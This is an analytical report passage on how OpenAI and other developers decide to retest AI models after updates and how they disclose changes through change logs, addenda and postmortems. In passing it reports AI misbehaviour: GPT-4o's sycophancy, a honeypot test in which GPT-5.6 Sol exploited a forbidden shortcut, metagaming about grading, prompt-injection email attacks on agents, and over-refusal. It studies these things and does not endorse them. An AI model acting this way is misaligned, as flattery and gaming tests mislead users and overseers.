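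- further post-training materially changes the model's capabilities
- new uses or integrations into OpenAI's systems materially increase the risk
- a serious incident occurs

These triggers are broader than the Preparedness Framework's because they include changes in how OpenAI uses a model as well as changes in what the model can do. The definition of severe harm is also broader. The Preparedness Framework covers events that could kill or gravely injure thousands of people or cause hundreds of billions of dollars in damage, while the legal framework's threshold is more than 50 deaths or $1 billion in damage from a single incident.

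For its most capable models, OpenAI also checks every six months whether the report needs an update. It compares the model's current capabilities with those at the report's last update, which helps with the problem of small model updates. OpenAI could still miss a change for up to six months, which is longer than many versions of a model last.

OpenAI lists three situations in which it won't consider an update necessary at this check. The first is when the model's capabilities haven't materially changed. As worded, this exception would cover a model that had gained no new abilities but had become much easier to jailbreak. Such a change could still trigger an update if it undermined the original safety argument.

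An update is also unnecessary if OpenAI plans to release a more capable model in less than a month. This exception avoids a report on a model that will soon be surpassed. But it applies even if OpenAI keeps the older model available, and people may continue using that model long after its successor arrives.

The last exception is for a model that OpenAI considers similarly safe or safer under the Code's criteria. A developer would need recent evidence to make that comparison well, so using this exception may require some testing.

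OpenAI also says it "may from time to time" run lighter tests when it releases an updated model or has reason to think a model's risks have changed. This passage fits ordinary updates best, but it doesn't commit OpenAI to testing any particular one.

New York's RAISE Act takes effect on 1 January 2027, and Illinois's SB 315 requires audits from 2028. Audits could make a developer's own triggers for retesting more meaningful, but an auditor will struggle to show that a developer broke a rule about "material" changes if the developer never defined "material".

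California has sued OpenAI. According to ITPro's *OpenAI pens AI safety agreement with four firms*, the state's attorney general said the Hugging Face breach was one of 80 incidents that showed a "loss of control". Losing control of a model is a different complaint from failing to retest an updated one, so the case may do little to clarify what counts as a substantial modification.

### Applying the rules to three changes

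The same tests might be sensible after all three of the changes below, but the written rules treat them differently:

| Change | OpenAI's Preparedness Framework | EU duties, as OpenAI describes them | Is a safety retest clearly required? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Personality update | Applies if the update could plausibly take a dangerous capability past a new threshold | Apply if the update materially undermines the reasons for accepting the model's risks | No |
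| New system prompt | Applies if the change is significant and the old reports no longer fit | Apply if the prompt materially increases the risk | No, unless the safety argument relied on the old prompt |
| Lower-precision serving | Applies if the old reports no longer fit; a gain in capability is unlikely | Apply if the change materially undermines the reasons for accepting the model's risks | No, unless there is evidence that it weakened a safeguard |

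OpenAI's Preparedness Framework tracks only biological and chemical threats, cybersecurity and AI self-improvement, so a personality update may not trigger a retest even though it changes the weights. The framework doesn't cover sycophancy, and OpenAI moved persuasion outside it in April 2025. Goldman and Kahn (2025) reported at the time, in *OpenAI updated its safety framework*, that the company no longer treated mass manipulation as a critical risk.

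OpenAI's reasons were that persuasion didn't fit its definition of severe harm and that many of the problems needed solutions across society. It said it would keep studying persuasion and emotional well-being, and investigating misuse. In *OpenAI Preparedness Framework 2.0*, thezvi argues that OpenAI is still responsible for highly persuasive models and should evaluate risks long before they become problems.

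The legal framework includes "harmful manipulation", but OpenAI describes its approach as exploratory and has set no measurable levels of risk. Its examples are influence operations and election interference, which differ from a chatbot flattering its user. OpenAI also thinks monitoring after release may deal with manipulation better than testing beforehand. It caught GPT-4o's sycophancy this way, when people were already using the model.

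After that episode, OpenAI separately promised to test for sycophancy and let behavioural problems block a launch. That promise is therefore the strongest commitment that applies to a personality update. A developer that had made no such promise could probably skip sycophancy testing for a similar update and break none of the rules described here.

A new system prompt is unlikely to raise a model's underlying capability, but it could affect the safeguards. One possible argument OpenAI lists for a model's safety is that the model follows its instructions and that those instructions rule out ways of causing severe harm. If a Safeguards Report relies on that argument, deleting one of the instructions would remove part of the evidence. OpenAI should then have to reassess the deployment under its rule on changed conditions.

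Most prompt edits have no such role. The edit that made Grok talk about "white genocide" did obvious damage, but it would have fallen far short of OpenAI's definition of severe harm. The case for retesting is even weaker when a business writes its own prompt for the API, because OpenAI's examples of changed deployment conditions are all changes that OpenAI itself would make.

A rule based on capability gives a developer little reason to retest a model after lowering its precision. The greater risk is that the model will refuse harmful requests less often, as the experiments on 4-bit copies of small models showed. OpenAI may use a model's resistance to jailbreaks as part of its safety argument. That argument would no longer hold if a low-precision version refused far less often.

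OpenAI's duty to reassess would then depend on whether it knew about the fall. Under its description of the EU rules, it must reassess only if it has reasonable grounds to believe that something has undermined the safety argument. A company that checked only speed and answer quality after the switch might never have those grounds. Published evidence that quantization can damage refusals could be a reason to check, but it's unclear whether that evidence would be enough to require a full assessment.

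One passage in OpenAI's Preparedness Framework comes closer to a general testing requirement. The framework's security practices for models rated High include testing, documenting and approving all modifications to systems, applications and infrastructure before deployment. This should cover new serving software, and arguably a new system prompt. But this is a security rule, and OpenAI could satisfy it by confirming that a change works and creates no new vulnerability, without measuring refusals.

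### Should developers retest everything?

Developers have good reasons not to repeat a full assessment after every change. OpenAI argues in the Preparedness Framework that it can now improve models more often and with less training, so it needs automated tests that can keep up. Slower investigations would occasionally check that those tests are reliable. OpenAI also expects to reuse most safeguards from one deployment to the next. Repeating weeks of expert red teaming after a minor change, such as a different tone in greetings, would take those experts away from more dangerous models.

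Mandatory retests could also delay urgent fixes. If OpenAI had needed to repeat every test in a system card before it edited GPT-4o's system prompt to curb sycophancy, people would have used the faulty version for longer.

False alarms are another problem. Suppose a developer runs 20 independent tests after each update, and each has a 5% chance of reporting a change that isn't real. The chance of at least one false alarm is:

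*1 − 0.95²⁰ ≈ 64%*

If any failed test automatically blocked a release, the developer would delay most of its harmless updates and be tempted to loosen the tests.

The critics' best reply is that these arguments justify skipping a repeat of the whole assessment, but not skipping safety tests altogether. OpenAI's case for automated tests also supports using them on small updates, since their main advantage is that they are quick to repeat. Kaya's jailbreak comparison needed only 400 prompts. OpenAI already uses much more compute on safety elsewhere, estimating that its new monitoring adds roughly 20% to the compute used for the inference it monitors.

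The more basic criticism is that a developer shouldn't rely on its own prediction about an update to decide whether to test it. thezvi's concern about acting too late also applies here. A developer that waits for signs of a significant change before testing is most likely to miss the changes it didn't expect. OpenAI's experience with the Hugging Face breach supports this concern.

A reasonable rule would require the developer to run a short, fixed set of automated tests after any change to the weights, system prompt, safeguards or serving configuration. The tests should cover refusals, jailbreaks and sycophancy as well as dangerous capabilities, and should compare the new system with the last one the developer fully assessed. If a result was worrying, the developer would repeat that test on new prompts, then investigate more widely if the change was real. For an urgent fix, the developer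 could release first and test within a day or two.

Such a rule would still miss problems that nobody had thought to include, as OpenAI's review of GPT-4o did. Outside evaluators may help find them. ITPro reports that Transluce, one of four organisations OpenAI has invited to examine its internal work, will look for gaps in OpenAI's tests of alignment after post-training. OpenAI says it will give the evaluators access to checkpoints where an evaluation needs them. This could also let them compare an update directly with the previous version.

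OpenAI may already have most of the information needed to write more specific triggers. The *Frontier Governance Framework* says that when OpenAI accepts a model's risks, it records the foreseeable conditions under which its reasons "may no longer hold". For an agent, one condition might be that the system prompt no longer includes the instruction to ask before making a purchase. For a chatbot, it might be that the servers run the model at a different precision from the one OpenAI tested. If OpenAI published these conditions for each model, customers and auditors could check a particular change against them instead of arguing about whether it was "material".

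## How do developers disclose changes, and how complete is the record?

Developers announce many changes to their models but rarely publish new safety results alongside them. Between August 2024 and April 2025, OpenAI announced seven updates to GPT-4o in ChatGPT, and none of the notices included a safety score. New models and products now come with much fuller documentation, and since late 2025 OpenAI has also published test results for some updates to existing models.

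### Where the notices appear

OpenAI spreads its notices across several channels:

| Channel | Usual content | Usual gap |
|---|---|---|
| Release notes | A few sentences on how a model in ChatGPT has changed | Test scores |
| API changelog | Dates, model names, prices, features and bug fixes | How the model's behaviour has changed |
| Addendum | Safety scores for an update or a new variant | Updates that OpenAI considers minor |
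| System card with a change log | Corrections, new tests and appendices | Later changes to the model itself |
| Postmortem | Cause, timeline and planned fixes | Faults that nobody noticed |

The changelog entries for the alias "chat-latest" are typical. OpenAI announced four new versions between June and November 2026 in nearly the same words, without describing how any of them behaved.

The changelog is more useful for technical changes. On 3 September, OpenAI warned API customers that GPT-6 Astra doesn't return logprobs, which rules out the cheapest way for outsiders to detect a changed model. On 25 September, it announced a fix for a bug that made GPT-6 Sol and GPT-6 Luna worse at understanding images, and advised customers who use images to rerun their evaluations. OpenAI's safety results for both models are in an appendix to the Astra card. The card's change log has an entry from four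 days after the fix, but none about the bug or whether it affected OpenAI's own tests.

Readers also have to know where to look. When OpenAI updated GPT-4o in March 2025, Willison (2025) complained in *GPT-4o got another update in ChatGPT* that the release notes were "limited to a single tweet". But OpenAI's *Model Release Notes* have a much longer entry under the same date. The company keeps separate *ChatGPT release notes* for product features such as account switching.

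Cards can change after publication too. According to a note reproduced by ConductAtlas, a site that tracks changes to web pages, OpenAI updated the GPT-5.5 card on 24 April 2026, a day after publishing it, to add information about API safeguards. For o1, OpenAI had put the date of its late addition in a footnote. Readers can tell from a dated note that a card has changed, but they need a saved copy to see what it contained before.

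OpenAI has recently documented more of its updates. In August 2026, it published a card for new versions of GPT-5.6 Sol and Luna. It labelled the versions by month because the July versions were still running in Codex and ChatGPT Work. Its *Deployment safety* page lists two more addenda for updates in October, one for GPT-6 Sol and Luna together and one for Luna alone.

### Six changes to the GPT-6 Astra card

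OpenAI published the Astra card on 3 September 2026 and logged six changes over the next four weeks. The two from 9 September affect how readers should interpret the results. OpenAI specified which alignment tests it had built after training Astra. Those tests are better evidence that good behaviour carries over to new situations, because the model can't have trained on them. OpenAI also rewrote its section on metagaming, in which a model reasons about how it will be graded or monitored, and removed a plot comparing models.

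On 22 September, OpenAI added the appendix on Sol and Luna and corrected Astra's health scores. The log entry for the correction gives neither the old scores nor the new ones, so it doesn't show how much they changed.

The third entry that day records that OpenAI "slightly updated" five of the alignment tests and put Astra's new scores in the appendix. Astra now has two sets of results under the same test names, so a quoted score is ambiguous without the test version. One of the five tests uses a honeypot, a tempting but forbidden shortcut planted in difficult hacking problems. In the updated version, GPT-5.6 Sol tried to exploit the shortcut in 59.6% of cases and Astra never did.

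The last entry, from 29 September, adds an appendix on dots, OpenAI's always-on agents. Each dot has its own cloud computer and browser, and can follow up on work by text message, email or Slack. OpenAI did a lot of new testing for the appendix. It reran alignment tests with simulated time budgets of up to a year and added several tests of its own:

| New test for dots | Result |
|---|---|
| Inboxes of 500 emails, 166 of them attacks | No attack succeeded in 100 runs |
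| A single attack email, refined after each failure | No success in 2,638 attempts |
| Permissions or task limits that change during a task | Passed in 45 of 49 runs |
| Notifications that encourage unjustified actions | No misbehaviour in 151 tasks |
| Safeguards against high-risk hacking | Blocked 87.5% in dots, compared with 85% in Codex |

The email results are encouraging, but the test covered only 100 inboxes, so the true rate of successful attacks could still be as high as about 3% per inbox. OpenAI also wrote the attacks with a version of GPT-Red, the automated attacker it uses to train Astra to resist them, so attackers Astra hasn't trained against might succeed more often.

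Human red teamers found weaknesses in how dots handled sensitive information and asked for confirmation. OpenAI changed its confirmation policies and retested selected scenarios. It launched dots with some known vulnerabilities, reasoning that the attacks usually took a lot of setup and were often hard to reproduce.

The appendix has no new tests of dangerous capabilities. OpenAI repeats Astra's ratings for biology and cybersecurity. That makes little difference in cybersecurity, where Astra is already at the top level. In biology, the repeated rating rests on the assumption that an agent working for long periods with helpers couldn't achieve much more than Astra did in the original tests.

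None of the six entries records a change to Astra's weights or to the safeguards on the existing product. OpenAI may not have made any such changes, but the log can't establish that, because OpenAI uses it to track changes to the document.

### What the GPT-5 addendum reported

On 3 October 2025, OpenAI updated GPT-5 Instant, ChatGPT's default model, to respond better to people in distress. It published the test results 24 days later, in OpenAI's *Addendum to GPT-5 System Card* (2025), which compares the new version with the one from 15 August:

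| Test | 15 August | 3 October |
|---|---|---|
| Mental health: acceptable answers | 27.3% | 92.6% |
| Emotional reliance: acceptable answers | 50.7% | 97.6% |
| Self-harm instructions: acceptable answers | 80.5% | 89.0% |
| Extremism: acceptable answers | 93.3% | 92.5% |
| Attack planning with images: acceptable answers | 100% | 99.5% |
| Illicit requests with images: acceptable answers | 99.0% | 98.6% |
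| SimpleQA (short factual questions): correct | 46% | 44% |
| SimpleQA: hallucinated | 49% | 52% |

Twelve of the 13 text categories improved, as did jailbreak resistance on all four groups of prompts. The declines on extremism and images are small enough to be noise. The rise in hallucinations, or invented answers, is probably real, because SimpleQA has about 4,000 questions. If both SimpleQA figures are shares of all the questions, the new version left about 4% unanswered instead of 5%, so it may guess slightly more often.

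OpenAI published the worse scores without comment. It didn't mention them in the release note of 3 October or in the blog post that accompanied the addendum.

One of the largest gains was on the mental health test, where unacceptable answers fell by about 90%, from 72.7% to 7.4%. OpenAI estimated a smaller fall, 65%, in real traffic. It had built the test around conversations that its existing models handled badly, which left more room for improvement than ordinary use does.

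OpenAI created the mental health and emotional reliance tests for this update and ran them on the August version afterwards. The public therefore had no scores for the August version's two weakest areas during the seven weeks when it was the default. OpenAI has since added both subjects to its standard tests for new models. The *GPT‑5.1 Instant and GPT‑5.1 Thinking System Card Addendum* also includes baseline safety scores for the next version.

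The addendum has no scores for the launch version of GPT-5, so the record still has a gap between the launch card and the October version. The August version doesn't appear in the Model Release Notes either. OpenAI presumably announced it in the separate ChatGPT notes, which the addendum links to. Even so, the addendum, at only three pages, is the best public record of an ordinary update to one of these models.

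### GPT-4o from launch to retirement

GPT-4o has a much thinner record. This table combines the release notes with OpenAI's posts about sycophancy and routing, and leaves out added features such as voice and scheduled tasks:

| Date | Change in ChatGPT | Notice | Description of behaviour | New safety results |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 12 August 2024 | New version | Yes | None, except that users tended to prefer it | None |
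| 3 September 2024 | New version | Yes | Better use of files and memory | None |
| 3 October 2024 | Training for canvas, a shared editing space | Yes | When to open a canvas and how to edit | None |
| 20 November 2024 | New version | Yes | More natural writing, better use of files | None |
| 29 January 2025 | New version with more recent knowledge | Yes | Detailed, including more emojis | None |
| 27 March 2025 | New version | Yes | Detailed, including fewer emojis | None |
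| 25 April 2025 | The sycophantic version | Yes | "Subtle changes", with no mention of flattery | None |
| 27 April 2025 | System prompt edit to reduce sycophancy | Only afterwards, in a blog post | Purpose only | None |
| 28–29 April 2025 | Return to an earlier version | Yes | Detailed, in two blog posts | None |
| 12 May 2025 | System prompt edit for image generation | Yes | One sentence | None |
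| September–October 2025 | Sensitive messages go to other models | Yes | Which messages and which models | Comparison with GPT-5 |
| 13 February 2026 | Retirement from ChatGPT | Yes, 15 days ahead | Not applicable | None |

The notes begin in July 2024, so they can't show whether OpenAI updated GPT-4o in its first two months. OpenAI counted five major updates by May 2025 but didn't list them, so readers can't match them to the seven updates in the notes.

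OpenAI wrote in its first entry that it would like to explain exactly how the model's responses had changed, but acknowledged that measuring and communicating such changes was still a research problem. Its later entries were more detailed but mostly described improvements. The April entry said the model was "more proactive", which gave readers no reason to expect that it would validate their doubts or encourage impulsive actions.

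The only safety results came near the end, and they were about GPT-4o's replacement. Clinicians who compared the two models' answers in difficult conversations found that the October version of GPT-5 gave 39% fewer undesired answers than GPT-4o on mental health, 52% fewer on self-harm and suicide, and 42% fewer on emotional reliance. These results showed GPT-4o users that the newer model was safer, but not whether GPT-4o itself had become better or worse since its launch.

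### Did OpenAI keep its promise?

After the sycophancy episode, OpenAI promised to announce updates to ChatGPT's models "whether 'subtle' or not", and to explain their known limitations.

OpenAI has often kept the first part of its promise. It announced the small GPT-4o prompt edit of 12 May 2025 and, in March 2026, even an update to make GPT-5.3 Instant use fewer teasers such as "You'll never believe…".

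But the notes have at least two lapses. In June 2025, OpenAI withdrew a version of o4-mini that it had deployed less than a week earlier, and the notes didn't mention that version until the withdrawal. On 10 January 2026, OpenAI reduced how long GPT-5.2 Thinking spent on answers at two settings and accidentally did the same at a third, Extended, the longest of the three. The notes list this under 4 February, when OpenAI restored the Extended setting after 25 days.

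The notes list no updates to GPT-4o itself after 12 May 2025. OpenAI may have left the model unchanged for its last nine months, but outsiders can't confirm that from the notes.

OpenAI has mostly failed to keep the second part of its promise. By August 2026, the notes had nine later entries about changes to existing models. Only one, on ChatGPT's voice mode in June 2025, lists known limitations, including occasional drops in audio quality and unintended sounds resembling adverts. The clearest omission is the hallucination score missing from the entry for the October 2025 update to GPT-5. OpenAI may not have had the score when it wrote that entry, but it didn't add it after publishing it elsewhere.

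### Records at other developers

Anthropic has given more detail than OpenAI about who was affected by a failure. In its postmortem on the 2025 server bugs, it published the share of requests that were misrouted on each platform. OpenAI never published how many people had used the sycophantic GPT-4o.

xAI's public files on GitHub are a better record of prompt edits than occasional release notes, though they didn't prevent Grok's failure in July 2025.

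*It's the Thought that Counts* could not rerun its test on the Gemini versions that Google had phased out, and even a complete notice of the changes would not have made that possible.

### Why postmortems follow complaints

Ordinary users could easily notice GPT-4o's flattery, Grok's praise of Hitler and the stray Thai words in Claude's answers. Once people complain publicly, a company has a strong reason to explain what happened, but it has much less reason to publicise a fault that nobody outside the company has found.

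Complaints also expose some safety problems better than others. A nurse who can't get an answer about a vaccine may well complain, but someone who gets help with a crime probably won't. The public record therefore probably contains more cases of models refusing too much than too little.

Individuals have a hard time noticing rare failures, even ones they would object to. Suppose an update raises the rate of bad answers to health questions from 1% to 2%. Someone who asks 20 such questions has an 18% chance of seeing at least one bad answer before the update and a 33% chance after it. Most people would see none either way, and those who saw any couldn't tell that the rate had changed.

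Developers can detect such changes because they see all the traffic. OpenAI withdrew the o4-mini version after its automated monitoring found an increase in content flags, apparently without waiting for public complaints. OpenAI's one-sentence notice left out the size of the increase and the kind of content involved. If OpenAI published its flag rates before and after each update, outsiders could see changes that no single user would notice, though they would also need to know whether the monitoring had changed.
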